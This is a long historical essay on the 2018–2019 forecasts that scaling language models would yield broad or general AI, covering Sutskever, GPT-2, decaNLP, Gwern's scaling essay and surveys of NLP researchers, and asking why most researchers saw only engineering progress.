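Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its research director, made a forecast specifically about language models four months before GPT. He made it in *OpenAI Meta-Learning and Self-Play* (Sutskever, 2018), a lecture to an MIT course on AGI, given on 1 February according to the blog summary *Ilya Sutskever*. Most of the lecture was about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards.

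In the question period, a listener described language understanding as a step towards AGI, called the current text generators "pretty abysmal" and asked what research might improve them. Sutskever agreed that the situation was far from great. Then he said that "simply training bigger, deeper language models will go surprisingly far". He imagined a model with a thousand layers, which he expected to be "pretty amazing", and said OpenAI did not yet have the computing power for it. (GPT-3, two years later, had 96.)

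He hedged this by saying that deep learning still had "some fundamental things missing". As an example, he said that engineers train a model and then freeze it, so it stops learning. He expected models to get "another important boost" from learning and computing more while in use.

Later in the same session, Sutskever said that people would one day build a computer that can do anything better than a human, because "the brain is physical", but he declined to say when. He said this within a few minutes of his claim about scaling language models, but he did not say that scaling them would lead to such a computer. The blog summary rewords his forecast about language models to say that bigger models "will achieve surprising results" and presents it as a famous prediction, though he made it in answer to a question about a subject he had not chosen. *Ilya Sutskever’s Talk Transcript at ScaledML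 2018* (Hart, 2018) records a talk from that spring that again begins with reinforcement learning.

Sutskever made his boldest public statement on 9 November 2018, a month after BERT, at an industry conference in San Jose. He said that OpenAI had reviewed six years of progress and concluded that "near term AGI should be taken as a serious possibility". According to Synced's *OpenAI Founder* (2018), he did not guarantee that it would happen, and he urged researchers to start preparing for risks such as badly specified goals and malicious use.

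He based his case for AGI on progress across deep learning. Synced lists the fall in ImageNet errors from 26% to 3.1%, better machine translation, realistic generated images, wins at Go and video games, and the 300,000-fold growth in computing, but not pretrained language models. The programme of the AI Frontiers Conference (2018) shows that he did cover them, as proof that "pre-training and finetuning can achieve a significant improvement over state of the art". So in that talk he used the language results to support the claim about reuse rather than the case for AGI.

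Synced contrasted Sutskever with the psychologist Gary Marcus, who argued that deep learning was unlikely to produce AGI alone and that people should treat it "not as a universal solvent, but simply as one tool among many". The two disagreed more about whether the rapid gains of the previous six years would continue for the next six than about what the systems of 2018 could do.

### A document known only from later accounts

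Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, has said in interviews that he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" in 2017, while working at OpenAI. By his account, it argued that clever methods matter much less than a few basic ingredients: the amount of computing, the amount and quality of data, the length of training, and a training goal that one can keep scaling up. He has said it was about AI in general, not language models in particular.

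He did not publish the document then, so nobody outside OpenAI could have learned from it or disputed it in 2018. He also gave his account after the idea had made his company valuable. The public analysis of computing that he wrote with Hernandez is consistent with his account, since it treats computing as a main driver of progress. But it is much more cautious than the title of the 2017 document, and it shows only that he held a version of the scale claim by May 2018.

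### Ten labelled tasks or one large model

Some researchers wanted broader systems but did not expect scale to produce them. Bryan McCann, who had led the work on CoVe, and his colleagues at Salesforce published the Natural Language Decathlon (decaNLP) in June 2018, the month OpenAI released GPT. In decaNLP, a single network does ten tasks, including translation, summarization, question answering, sentiment analysis and pronoun resolution. McCann's team rewrote every task as a question about a passage. For example, the network might receive an article with the question "What is the summary?" and then an English sentence with a question asking for the German translation. Because the question specified the task, the network did not need a separate output layer for each one.

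The team trained this network on labelled examples of all ten tasks together. It could do ten tasks because people had assembled ten datasets, and doing an unrelated eleventh task well would normally have required another dataset. The team took the usual view that generality was a matter of design and data collection.

In its GPT-2 paper of February 2019, OpenAI cited decaNLP and proposed dropping the labelled datasets. It argued that the web already contains examples of many tasks, such as an English phrase followed by its French translation, or a long post followed by "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") and a summary. A model that predicts all the text perfectly must also predict the summaries, so the goal of next-word prediction already includes the training goal for summarization. This does not show that a real network will predict text well enough to learn the task. To find out, OpenAI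 trained transformers of four sizes, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on text from 8 million web pages and tested them without fine-tuning.

The results ranged from records to near failure:

- On pronoun questions like the one about the trophy and the suitcase, the largest model got 70.7% right, seven points above the previous record.
- On factual questions that people had typed into Google, it answered 4.1% correctly. The smallest model answered less than 1%.
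- From French to English it scored 11.5 on BLEU, far below systems built for translation, though OpenAI had tried to remove non-English pages and only about 10 megabytes of French remained.
- Its summaries of news stories were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the story.

"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners", OpenAI's 2019 paper on GPT-2, reported that larger models did better "in a log-linear fashion across tasks", meaning that multiplying the size by a given factor brought a roughly equal gain each time. The four models differed only in size, so this was the best evidence yet that size alone could add abilities nobody had trained for, though most of those abilities were still too weak to use. The paper described existing systems as "narrow experts rather than competent generalists". OpenAI hoped for more general ones, meaning systems that do many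 language tasks without labelled data, but the paper did not forecast human-level AI.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, published "GPT-2 As Step Toward General Intelligence" within a week of the model's release. A machine-learning researcher had told him that GPT-2 was only a "brute-force statistical pattern matcher" that blended up the internet, and Alexander replied, in effect, that the description might fit people too. He was impressed that a program built to predict text had gained some ability to translate and summarize, which nobody had set out to teach it.

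That is the general-capability claim applied to a language model, published before anyone knew how GPT-3 would turn out. He called GPT-2 a step but did not forecast when, or at what model size, the next steps would come. The researcher's complaint fairly described GPT-2's output, which often lost coherence after a few paragraphs. They disagreed about whether this weakness would shrink as models grew, and four models from one laboratory could not settle that.

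Sutskever remained cautious after GPT-2. In *A Conversation with Ilya Sutskever*, an interview with the podcast host Byron Reese, he said that deep learning would probably stay in use until people built general intelligence, but that "important missing pieces exist". He said learning from unlabelled text was starting to "show signs of life" and put AGI an unknown number of years away, perhaps tens.

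| Date | Who | Forecast | Claim | Main hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | Hestness and colleagues | Errors fall predictably with more data and larger models | Scale | Every curve has a floor |
| February 2018 | Sutskever, at MIT | Larger language models "will go surprisingly far" | Scale | Fundamental things are missing |
| May 2018 | OpenAI | Training runs may keep growing fast, and people should prepare | Scale, with a hint of general capability | Past trends cannot show how long |
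| July 2018 | Carey | The trend could pass brain-sized milestones | General capability, if the learning method is good enough | Nobody can pay for it beyond ten years |
| November 2018 | Sutskever, in Synced | Near-term AGI is a "serious possibility" | General capability, from deep learning as a whole | No guarantee |
| February 2019 | The GPT-2 paper | Larger models do more tasks without labels | Scale | Many results were poor |
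| February 2019 | Alexander | GPT-2 is a step toward general intelligence | General capability, from a language model | No date or size |

### One observer's account of the laboratories

The most detailed account of who believed in scaling is *The Scaling Hypothesis* (Gwern, 2020), an essay that the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen wrote after GPT-3 appeared and has edited since. He distinguished a strong hypothesis, that a simple design will become ever more intelligent as people enlarge it, from a weak one, that researchers must invent each part of a mind separately and can then scale the parts. He attributed the strong version to "Sutskever, Amodei and others" at OpenAI and the weak one to DeepMind. He thought Google Brain, the Google group where much of the work on transformers took place, was too focused on products to make such a bet.

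Gwern was an outsider interpreting the laboratories' papers and public remarks, and he wrote with open contempt for the doubters. His account probably makes each laboratory look more united than it was. Google's Jeff Dean, for example, had wanted models much larger than BERT. Gwern's account of his own views is more reliable because it is unflattering. He had been "highly skeptical" of the idea and had expected the gains to tail off before models reached GPT-3's size.

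The essay also gives a reason, which most of the 2018 statements lacked, why better prediction might lead to general ability. A program that guesses at random needs 8 bits to identify each character of a text. Learning how common each letter is cuts this to about 5 bits, and learning the vocabulary cuts it to between 3 and 4. A model near 2 bits writes sentences that make sense, and people need only about 0.7. The later improvements are tiny, but they depend on following a plot or an argument. For example, knowing whether a character called Janelle is "he" or "she" saves less than 0.02 bits per character. On this view, the flat curves that Hestness and colleagues found for language are compatible with large gains in ability.

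Gwern admitted that the argument had long struck him as "too much like a magic trick". The argument shows that a perfect predictor of human text would need something like understanding, but not that any network people could afford to train would predict text almost perfectly. He also conceded in his essay that he knew of nobody who had predicted, with numbers, that GPT-3's new abilities would appear at its size.

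### Whether the computing trend held

OpenAI trained GPT with about 0.96 petaflop/s-days of compute and GPT-3 with 3,640, according to the figures reported for each. Compute therefore grew about 3,800-fold in less than two years, doubling roughly every two months. On that comparison, the training compute of OpenAI's language models grew even faster than the trend OpenAI had published in 2018.

The computing used in the largest AI experiments did not keep doubling every 3.4 months. GPT-3 used only about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero had two and a half years before, while the trend would have meant more than 500 times as much. The forum post *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* found less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, where the trend implied about ten. For systems from 2012 to mid-2021, the doubling time was 6.2 months. Brockman's five-year expectation was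 therefore wrong, and Carey was right to treat his own dates as upper limits.

GPT-3 was possible without the trend in *AI and compute* continuing, because the first GPT had used so little computing. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about as much computing as DeepMind had already used for a Go program. A reader in 2018 could have rejected the extrapolation in *AI and compute* and still expected far larger language models, since the largest experiment of the day had used almost 2,000 times as much computing as GPT.

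### What GPT-3 could do

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. When a user put a few worked examples of a task in the prompt, the model could often answer new examples correctly without any change to its parameters. It unscrambled anagrams, translated text, and answered analogy questions from an old version of the SAT, an American college admission test.

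Arithmetic shows the effect of size most clearly. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 added two-digit numbers correctly every time, while a version with 13 billion parameters was right about half the time. GPT-3 got about 80% of three-digit sums right and less than 10% of five-digit ones. It also did no better than guessing on a SuperGLUE task that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

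These results strongly support the scale claim. They support the general-capability claim less directly, because doing a wide range of language tasks is still some way from doing most intellectual work. Gwern himself called GPT-3 an "idiot savant of text". He also reported that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's prediction loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but he seems to have mixed two units. In the units of the second figure, GPT-2's loss is about 2.3, so the loss fell by about a quarter. If anything, the correction supports his argument that small gains in prediction can bring large changes in ability.

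In 2020 he thought it unlikely that many organizations would change their approach because of GPT-3, "much less kick off an 'arms race'", but they did. In an editorial note of October 2025, he answered "Roughly, yes" to his earlier question about whether people would soon be discussing models 100 times larger.

### What developers added to pretraining

The chat systems that followed GPT-3 depended on further training, not only on greater size. GPT-3 itself continued whatever text it received, so it might respond to a question with more questions. OpenAI therefore trained it further on examples of people following instructions, and then on human judgements of which of its answers was better. Sutskever had described the second method at MIT in 2018, using a simulated leg. People clicked on the better of two video clips, a program learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning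 trained the leg to move in ways the program predicted people would prefer. The leg learned to do backflips from about 500 clicks. Early in 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained with both methods, to those of the full GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

From 2024, developers also used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, which taught models to work through long chains of steps before replying. They connected the models to search engines and let them write and run programs. Sutskever had forecast two boosts in 2018, and letting a model compute for longer before it answers is close to one of them. The other was letting a model keep learning while in use, which most products don't do, since their parameters usually stay fixed between releases.

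The claim that pretraining alone would lead to general ability has therefore never been tested fairly, because developers stopped relying on it alone. The weaker claim, that a heavily scaled language model would be the base on which other methods work, has held up very well. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* reports that Sutskever told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that companies seemed to be using more computing for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, though his source was what people said on Twitter. Sutskever, the person most closely associated with the 2018 forecast, now expects less from scale than he did then. According to the same summary, he predicted that another hundredfold increase would make a difference but would not transform what AI can do.

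### The dispute in 2026

People still disagree about whether the resulting systems are general AI or will lead to it. In September 2026, Marcus disputed that OpenAI's latest flagship, GPT-6 Astra, was AGI, as Expansión reported in an article headed "AGI has arrived". The computer scientist Yann LeCun called large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence in a September report by the French magazine Alliancy. By contrast, Amodei wrote in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", from the same month, that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, "is starting to happen across the industry".

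Amodei was describing a direction and did not claim that present systems are general, so he and Marcus could both be right. LeCun's objection conflicts more directly with Amodei's statement but is harder to test, because current systems combine a pretrained language model with reinforcement learning, tools and often images. If such a system reached human-level ability, people could still argue about whether the language model had been the path to it or only one part of the system.

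## Why most researchers saw engineering progress

The few people who talked publicly about general AI in 2018 rarely based their arguments on language models. The papers that introduced the new models did not discuss general AI.

| Work (2018) | How to reuse the model | What the authors measured | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| ULMFiT (January) | Fine-tune the whole language model and add two new layers | Error rates on six text-classification datasets | Reuse; expects better language models to help further |
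| ELMo (February) | Freeze the network and feed its vectors into an existing system | Scores on six tasks, with a separate system for each | Reuse |
| GPT (June) | Fine-tune the whole transformer on inputs rewritten as one sequence | Scores on a dozen datasets, and a few zero-shot tests | Reuse in the paper; scale in the blog post |
| Ruder's essay (July) | Download a pretrained model in place of word vectors | Nothing new; it collected the results of ELMo, ULMFiT and GPT | Reuse |
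| BERT (October) | Fine-tune the whole transformer with one new layer | Scores on 11 tasks, three of them repeated for six model sizes | Reuse; scale, in a section near the end |

All five works make the reuse claim and none makes the general-capability claim, so researchers who described the results as better transfer learning summarized them accurately. It is harder to explain why so few people took up the scale claim or asked where it might lead, since anyone who read the BERT paper to the end had seen it.

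Six explanations are plausible, and several may be true together. Most of the evidence comes from what researchers said later. Quanta Magazine interviewed 19 current and former NLP researchers for its oral history of April 2025. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues asked 327 active researchers whether they agreed with a list of disputed statements, and what share of their colleagues they thought would agree.

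### A separate score for every task

Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of BERT for each task. The copies started from the same parameters, but one trained to judge film reviews could not mark answers in a paragraph. The GLUE ranking averaged the scores of nine such copies. This kind of test could not show whether one model could do many tasks at once, or do a task without labelled training. Tal Linzen, a co-author of HANS, told Quanta Magazine that even five years earlier he would never have expected that typing an instruction into a language model would get it to do the task. The only 2018 experiments that hinted at this were GPT's zero-shot tests, and the scores there were mostly poor.

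However, fine-tuned scores were a good way to notice the effect of size. Bowman, who helped run the GLUE ranking and often checked new entries by hand to make sure they were genuine, told Quanta he noticed how many were just old or simple ideas scaled up. The testing method therefore helps explain why few people asked about general ability, but not why few took the scale claim seriously.

### The ImageNet comparison

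The comparison with ImageNet, which also appears in the technical papers, encouraged people to expect a reusable tool. Devlin and colleagues cite fine-tuning ImageNet models as an effective recipe. Howard and Ruder list uses for better text classifiers, including spam and fraud detection, emergency response and the search for documents in lawsuits, and they thought fine-tuning a language model would be most useful for languages other than English, new tasks and tasks with few labels. Someone who learned about the subject through these examples would picture a cheaper way to build familiar products.

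But NLP researchers already expected this. Anna Rogers, a computational linguist in Copenhagen, told Quanta Magazine that the premise had been transfer learning since the word vectors of 2013. Researchers would have a model learn something from a large amount of text and hope that it helped with something else. She thinks even today's large language models follow the same principle. If she is right, Ruder's essay named what his colleagues already thought. Three of the four systems had also appeared before he wrote it. The comparison probably had more influence on consultants, journalists and engineers in other fields, who learned about the new models through it.

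### Doubts about the benchmarks

Researchers knew from March 2018 that a classifier could correctly label two-thirds of SNLI after seeing only one of the two sentences in each item, so they had good reason not to treat a higher score as better understanding. Similar doubts lasted into 2020, when Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, and his group first got access to GPT-3. Potts told Quanta Magazine that he planned to give it logic questions and show that it had only memorized what impressed everyone else. After several attempts, he had to admit to the group that it was "much more than a party trick".

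By 2022, many researchers distinguished a model's ability from its test scores. In that year's survey by Michael and colleagues, 51% of respondents thought a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense, but only 36% thought text-only tests could measure such understanding, even in principle. And 88% thought the field put too much effort into raising benchmark scores.

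Harder tests also gave researchers a reason to be cautious about BERT. It had beaten people on the first version of SQuAD, but the second version made the questions more realistic by including some that the paragraph doesn't answer, so a system has to recognize when to give no answer. On this version Devlin and colleagues raised the best F1 score from 78.0 to 83.1, while people scored 89.5.

Researchers used the models despite such doubts. Julian Michael, then a doctoral student, remembers that researchers dropped many projects when BERT came out. Rogers remembers her group deciding that they would "just have to work on BERT" because it was the trend. Researchers could doubt that BERT understood anything and still want its lower error rates, which is roughly what "engineering progress" meant.

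These doubts do not affect the claim about scale, though, because a sceptic who thought BERT exploited accidental clues had no reason to expect a larger model to exploit them less well. BERT's failures also became public only in 2019, after most people had formed their first opinion of it.

### Parts for modest hardware

Like the ELMo team, Devlin and colleagues had users with modest computers in mind. They wrote that anyone who started from the pretrained model could reproduce every result in the BERT paper in at most an hour on one of Google's cloud processors, or a few hours on a graphics processor. They also described a method that took less computation, in which researchers computed BERT's vectors for a dataset once and then ran many experiments with small networks on top. On named entity recognition, the best version of this method scored within 0.3 points of fine-tuning all of BERT.

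These choices helped a university group do a year's research on BERT without pretraining a model. The researchers downloaded a network whose size was already fixed. They could vary the task, the labelled data and the fine-tuning, and conferences were full of papers about these. They could not easily find out what a network ten times larger would do.

The same facts also allowed researchers to see a path to general AI. OpenAI and Google both released their models for anyone to download, and both claimed that larger models worked better. Jacob Devlin made the claim most plainly on a slide in January 2019, when thousands of people were already using his model, BERT, as a component in their own systems. The ease of using these models therefore explains what researchers worked on better than it explains what they believed.

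Unequal resources were also familiar in the field, which may have made BERT's cost seem less important. In *First Tragedy, then Parse*, Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues (2024) date the first era of large language models to 2005, when translation researchers began to use very large n-gram models. An n-gram model estimates the next word from counts of short word sequences in a body of text, so it improves with more text but needs more memory to store the counts. Saphra and colleagues argue that such differences in scale are temporary and that researchers can work to reduce them. They wrote the paper after ChatGPT to encourage colleagues, so it is not evidence of what people thought in 2018. But a researcher who remembered the n-gram era could reasonably have seen BERT Large as another expensive model that would soon be cheap, and drawn no larger lesson about size.

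### How much contact the laboratories had with academics

Bowman told Quanta Magazine that the people in industry who did much of the early work on scaling had never been closely involved with academic NLP. Academics saw them as outsiders, the two groups seldom talked, and their ideas of what was happening drifted apart. OpenAI fits this account, since it argued for more computing power in a blog post and Ruder didn't mention that argument when he recommended the GPT paper to his readers. Bowman also recalls that, after GPT-3, academics for a while frowned on studies focused on it because it was a private, paid product.

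It does not fit BERT, whose developers belonged to the same community as the academics. Kenton Lee co-wrote both the BERT paper and, at the University of Washington, the ELMo paper by Peters and colleagues. Google also organized a workshop in New York where academics could meet its researchers. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University and a co-author of HANS, told Quanta Magazine that Jakob Uszkoreit, one of the transformer's inventors, presented it there and stressed, almost teasingly, how little its design owed to any insight about language. The main reaction, she said, was that it was "all just hacks".

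Bowman's remark may also describe a later period, since he was explaining the quarrels that led to the 2022 survey. In that survey, Michael and colleagues found that 74% of respondents thought private firms had too much influence on the field, including 82% of those in universities and 58% of those in industry. This view was correlated with the view that the field focused too much on scale, more strongly than any other pair of questions from different parts of the survey. The rank correlation was 0.43, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. It does not show which opinion came first, and it is moderate enough that many people must have held one without the other.

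### How little evidence there was

In October 2018, only one table, from one laboratory, clearly showed that larger models did better on tasks with little labelled data. Devlin and colleagues mention two earlier experiments with less encouraging results. In a follow-up study, ELMo's developers enlarged their language model from two layers to four, which had mixed effects on later tasks. In 2016, Oren Melamud and colleagues found that increasing the hidden state from 200 to 600 numbers helped, but that a further increase to 1,000 did not. Devlin and colleagues offered a sensible explanation, though only as a hypothesis. They suspected that both teams had missed the benefit because they used the pretrained network as a fixed source of vectors and did not fine-tune it.

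Howard and Ruder wrote that most people in NLP thought fine-tuning was unhelpful, partly because a 2016 study had found that it failed between unrelated tasks. They blamed the training methods, and the 2018 results supported this explanation.

Even BERT's most surprising result, a 27-point gain on the scene-completion test SWAG, was weaker evidence for the value of larger models than it first seemed. The gain was over a system that used ELMo. Devlin and colleagues later added a score of 78.0 for GPT, an earlier pretrained transformer, which BERT Large beat by 8.3 points. Most of the gain had come from fine-tuning a pretrained transformer, and the rest from some mixture of size, more text and two-way training.

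There was almost no evidence in 2018 that pretraining would lead to general AI. Nobody had shown a language model gaining a new ability because it was larger. This lack of evidence justified caution, and it is the strongest of the six explanations for why nobody made that argument at the time.

Waiting for more data is a weaker explanation of attitudes to scale, because many researchers already had an expectation. Bowman told Quanta Magazine that the background assumption after BERT was that "Transformers aren't going to get much better than BERT without new breakthroughs." That was also a forecast, and there was less evidence for it than against it, since BERT's scores had risen with every increase in size.

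Researchers who held back only for lack of evidence should have changed their minds when it arrived, and some did. Christopher Callison-Burch, of the University of Pennsylvania, gave GPT-3 the tasks that his recent doctoral students had written dissertations on, and concluded that he could reproduce five years of a student's work in about a month. Others held views about language that new results did not easily change. Raymond Mooney, of the University of Texas, still thinks the transformer is conceptually the wrong model for processing language, though he says he didn't realize it could do amazing things when trained on a lot of data. Two years after GPT-3, Michael and colleagues found that 50% of survey respondents expected some important problems to require explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as grammar diagrams. Someone who expected this in 2018 had reason to think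 the gains would stop, however good the latest results were.

### A position in between

By 2021 some people held that scaling would keep working but would not lead to general intelligence. *larger language models may disappoint you*, by the blogger nostalgebraist (nost, 2021), is the most carefully argued version of this view. nost accepted the enthusiasts' argument that near-perfect prediction of text would require a large share of human abilities, and agreed that developers would keep reducing the error. But nost questioned whether each affordable increase in size would make the models noticeably smarter, because most of the abilities that people mean by "general intelligence" might depend on the last sliver of error, which would take an impossible amount of computing to remove.

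The enthusiasts replied that GPT-3 was plainly smarter than GPT-2. nost answered with a comparison from the GPT-3 paper. With worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 did about as well on most of the standard tasks as a fine-tuned BERT Large, a network about 500 times smaller. Either prompting hid much of what GPT-3 could do, or making the network 500 times larger had added very little. nost thought nobody could tell which, because prompting is a poor test. A language model is trained to continue a text as its likely author would, mistakes included, so a wrong answer doesn't show that the model lacks the ability. Fine-tuning is a fairer test because it trains the model directly on the task.

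nost also noticed a split between the people doing the work. Those who fine-tuned models mostly used small ones such as BERT and paid little attention to scale, while those interested in scale mostly relied on prompts and sometimes on whether the output "felt smart". Few people in either group fine-tuned very large models, which was the experiment that would have helped to settle the question. This describes 2021, but the two habits go back to 2018, when BERT's users took up fine-tuning and OpenAI tried out its zero-shot tests.

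In the essay, nost expected larger models to be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate all the routine language work one could almost imagine GPT-3 doing, and people would make wonderful things with them, but they would remain weak at abstract reasoning and little would come of it. The forecast about routine work has held up well, but the one about reasoning has not, since current models solve difficult problems in mathematics and write long working programs. Developers added reinforcement learning to get there, so this does not prove that size alone would have been enough. By the time the draft appeared in November 2021, nost had withdrawn some of its claims and added a note that a paper from that March had in fact described a fairer way to test GPT-style models.

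### What silence can show

Much of the case that researchers saw only engineering progress rests on what they left out of their papers. A conference paper has a page limit and reviewers who expect experiments, so an author who privately expected general AI would seldom say so there. Bayes' rule shows how little the omission proves:

p(believer | silent) = p(silent | believer) · p(believer) / p(silent)

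Suppose that 20% of authors believed scaling would lead to general AI, and that 95% of these believers and 99% of everyone else left the subject out of their papers (invented figures). Then 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.99 = 98.2% of authors left it out, and 0.19 / 0.982 = 19.3% of those were believers. A paper's silence on general AI would therefore lower the probability that its author was a believer by less than one percentage point.

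Asking people directly gives better evidence. For a session at the Deep Learning Indaba, a machine-learning meeting in South Africa in September 2018, Ruder and his co-organizers asked a range of NLP experts about the field's biggest open problems. Ruder summarized the answers in *The 4 Biggest Open Problems in NLP* (January 2019), which listed natural language understanding, languages with little data, reasoning about long or multiple documents, and datasets and evaluation. The experts broadly agreed that no current model really understood language.

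Scale came up in the discussion of long documents. Ruder wrote that there had been no time in the session to discuss whether reading whole books would require better models or just more data. He mentioned OpenAI's system for playing the video game Dota 2 as a sign of what existing methods could do with far more computing. But he thought that training a model to predict the next paragraph or chapter would probably be too inefficient to be useful. One of the best-known advocates of pretraining had therefore considered the scale claim and left it open, and the experts' list of problems did not include it. Asking experts for open problems may also have tilted their answers toward what systems couldn't do.

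The survey by Michael and colleagues is more systematic. It asked whether scaled-up versions of established techniques, given the computing power and data that could exist this century, will be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in NLP. Respondents guessed that 47% of their colleagues would agree, but 17% did, the largest gap between guess and answer in the survey. They also underestimated how many thought the field was too focused on scale, guessing 58% when the figure was 72%.

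Some of the gap may come from the method. Respondents chose their guess from five ranges, such as 40–60%, and the researchers averaged the midpoints. Anyone with no idea would probably choose the middle range, which pulls the average towards 50% even for a very unpopular view. Still, many researchers in 2022 thought belief in scaling was common when few of their colleagues held it, which is a reason not to judge a field by its most audible members.

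Respondents who rejected such a strong statement could still have believed a good deal in scale, since even someone who expected larger models to solve nine-tenths of the field's problems would have had to disagree. In the same survey, 57% agreed that recent large-scale models were significant steps toward AGI, which means that many respondents accepted a mild version of the general-capability claim but rejected the idea that scale would be enough. Nobody asked them whether bigger models would keep getting better.

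The sample also has limits. The 327 respondents were about 5% of the researchers who had recently published at least two papers in the field's main venues. Americans made up 58% of respondents, compared with 35% of the members of the main professional association, and more than a third of respondents had heard of the survey through Twitter. About 60% had published their first NLP research by 2017, so most were already in the field when BERT appeared, but a survey in 2022 does not show what they thought in 2018. Liam Dugan, then a new doctoral student, told Quanta Magazine that he read the survey's statements on his phone at a conference in 2022 and thought, "They sound like nutcases." ChatGPT came out a few months later, and he might well have answered differently in 2023.

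### Forecasts that people forget

Sutskever's remark that larger language models would "go surprisingly far" is famous because it came true. Suppose that in 2018 forty researchers had each made a different bold prediction with a one-in-twenty chance of being right. About two would probably have been right by luck, and those two would have been interviewed in 2025. To judge whether the believers in scale had special insight, one would also have to count the other predictions by similar people.

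Some confident forecasts had failed, such as Brockman's five-year forecast for the growth in computing. An older example comes from NLP. In 1954, after a computer had translated a few dozen Russian sentences into English, Léon Dostert of Georgetown University suggested that automatic translation in important areas might be achieved within three to five years. Twelve years later, a committee of scientists advised the US government that useful machine translation was not in sight, and much of the funding disappeared. Researchers who knew this history had good reason to discount confident forecasts, including the few that turned out to be right.

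People also remember mistaken dismissals better than correct ones. Thomas McCoy, who led the work on HANS, told Quanta Magazine that in the summer of 2017 members of his research team asked whether they should look into transformers, and everyone concluded that they were "clearly just a flash in the pan". The story is memorable because transformers succeeded. Later that year, Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues presented capsule networks, another new design, which attracted great interest but never displaced the existing ones. Many teams must have decided not to work on capsule networks, but people don't talk about those decisions now.

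Vague wording makes a fair count even harder. A forecast can be scored only if it has a date, a measurable outcome and preferably a probability. Hardly any statement from 2018 about language models has all three, and "surprisingly far" has none. The assumption that transformers would not get much better than BERT without new breakthroughs is a little easier to judge, because later models kept the transformer and were much better within two years. But Bowman described that assumption in 2025, and no one is known to have publicly committed to it in 2018.
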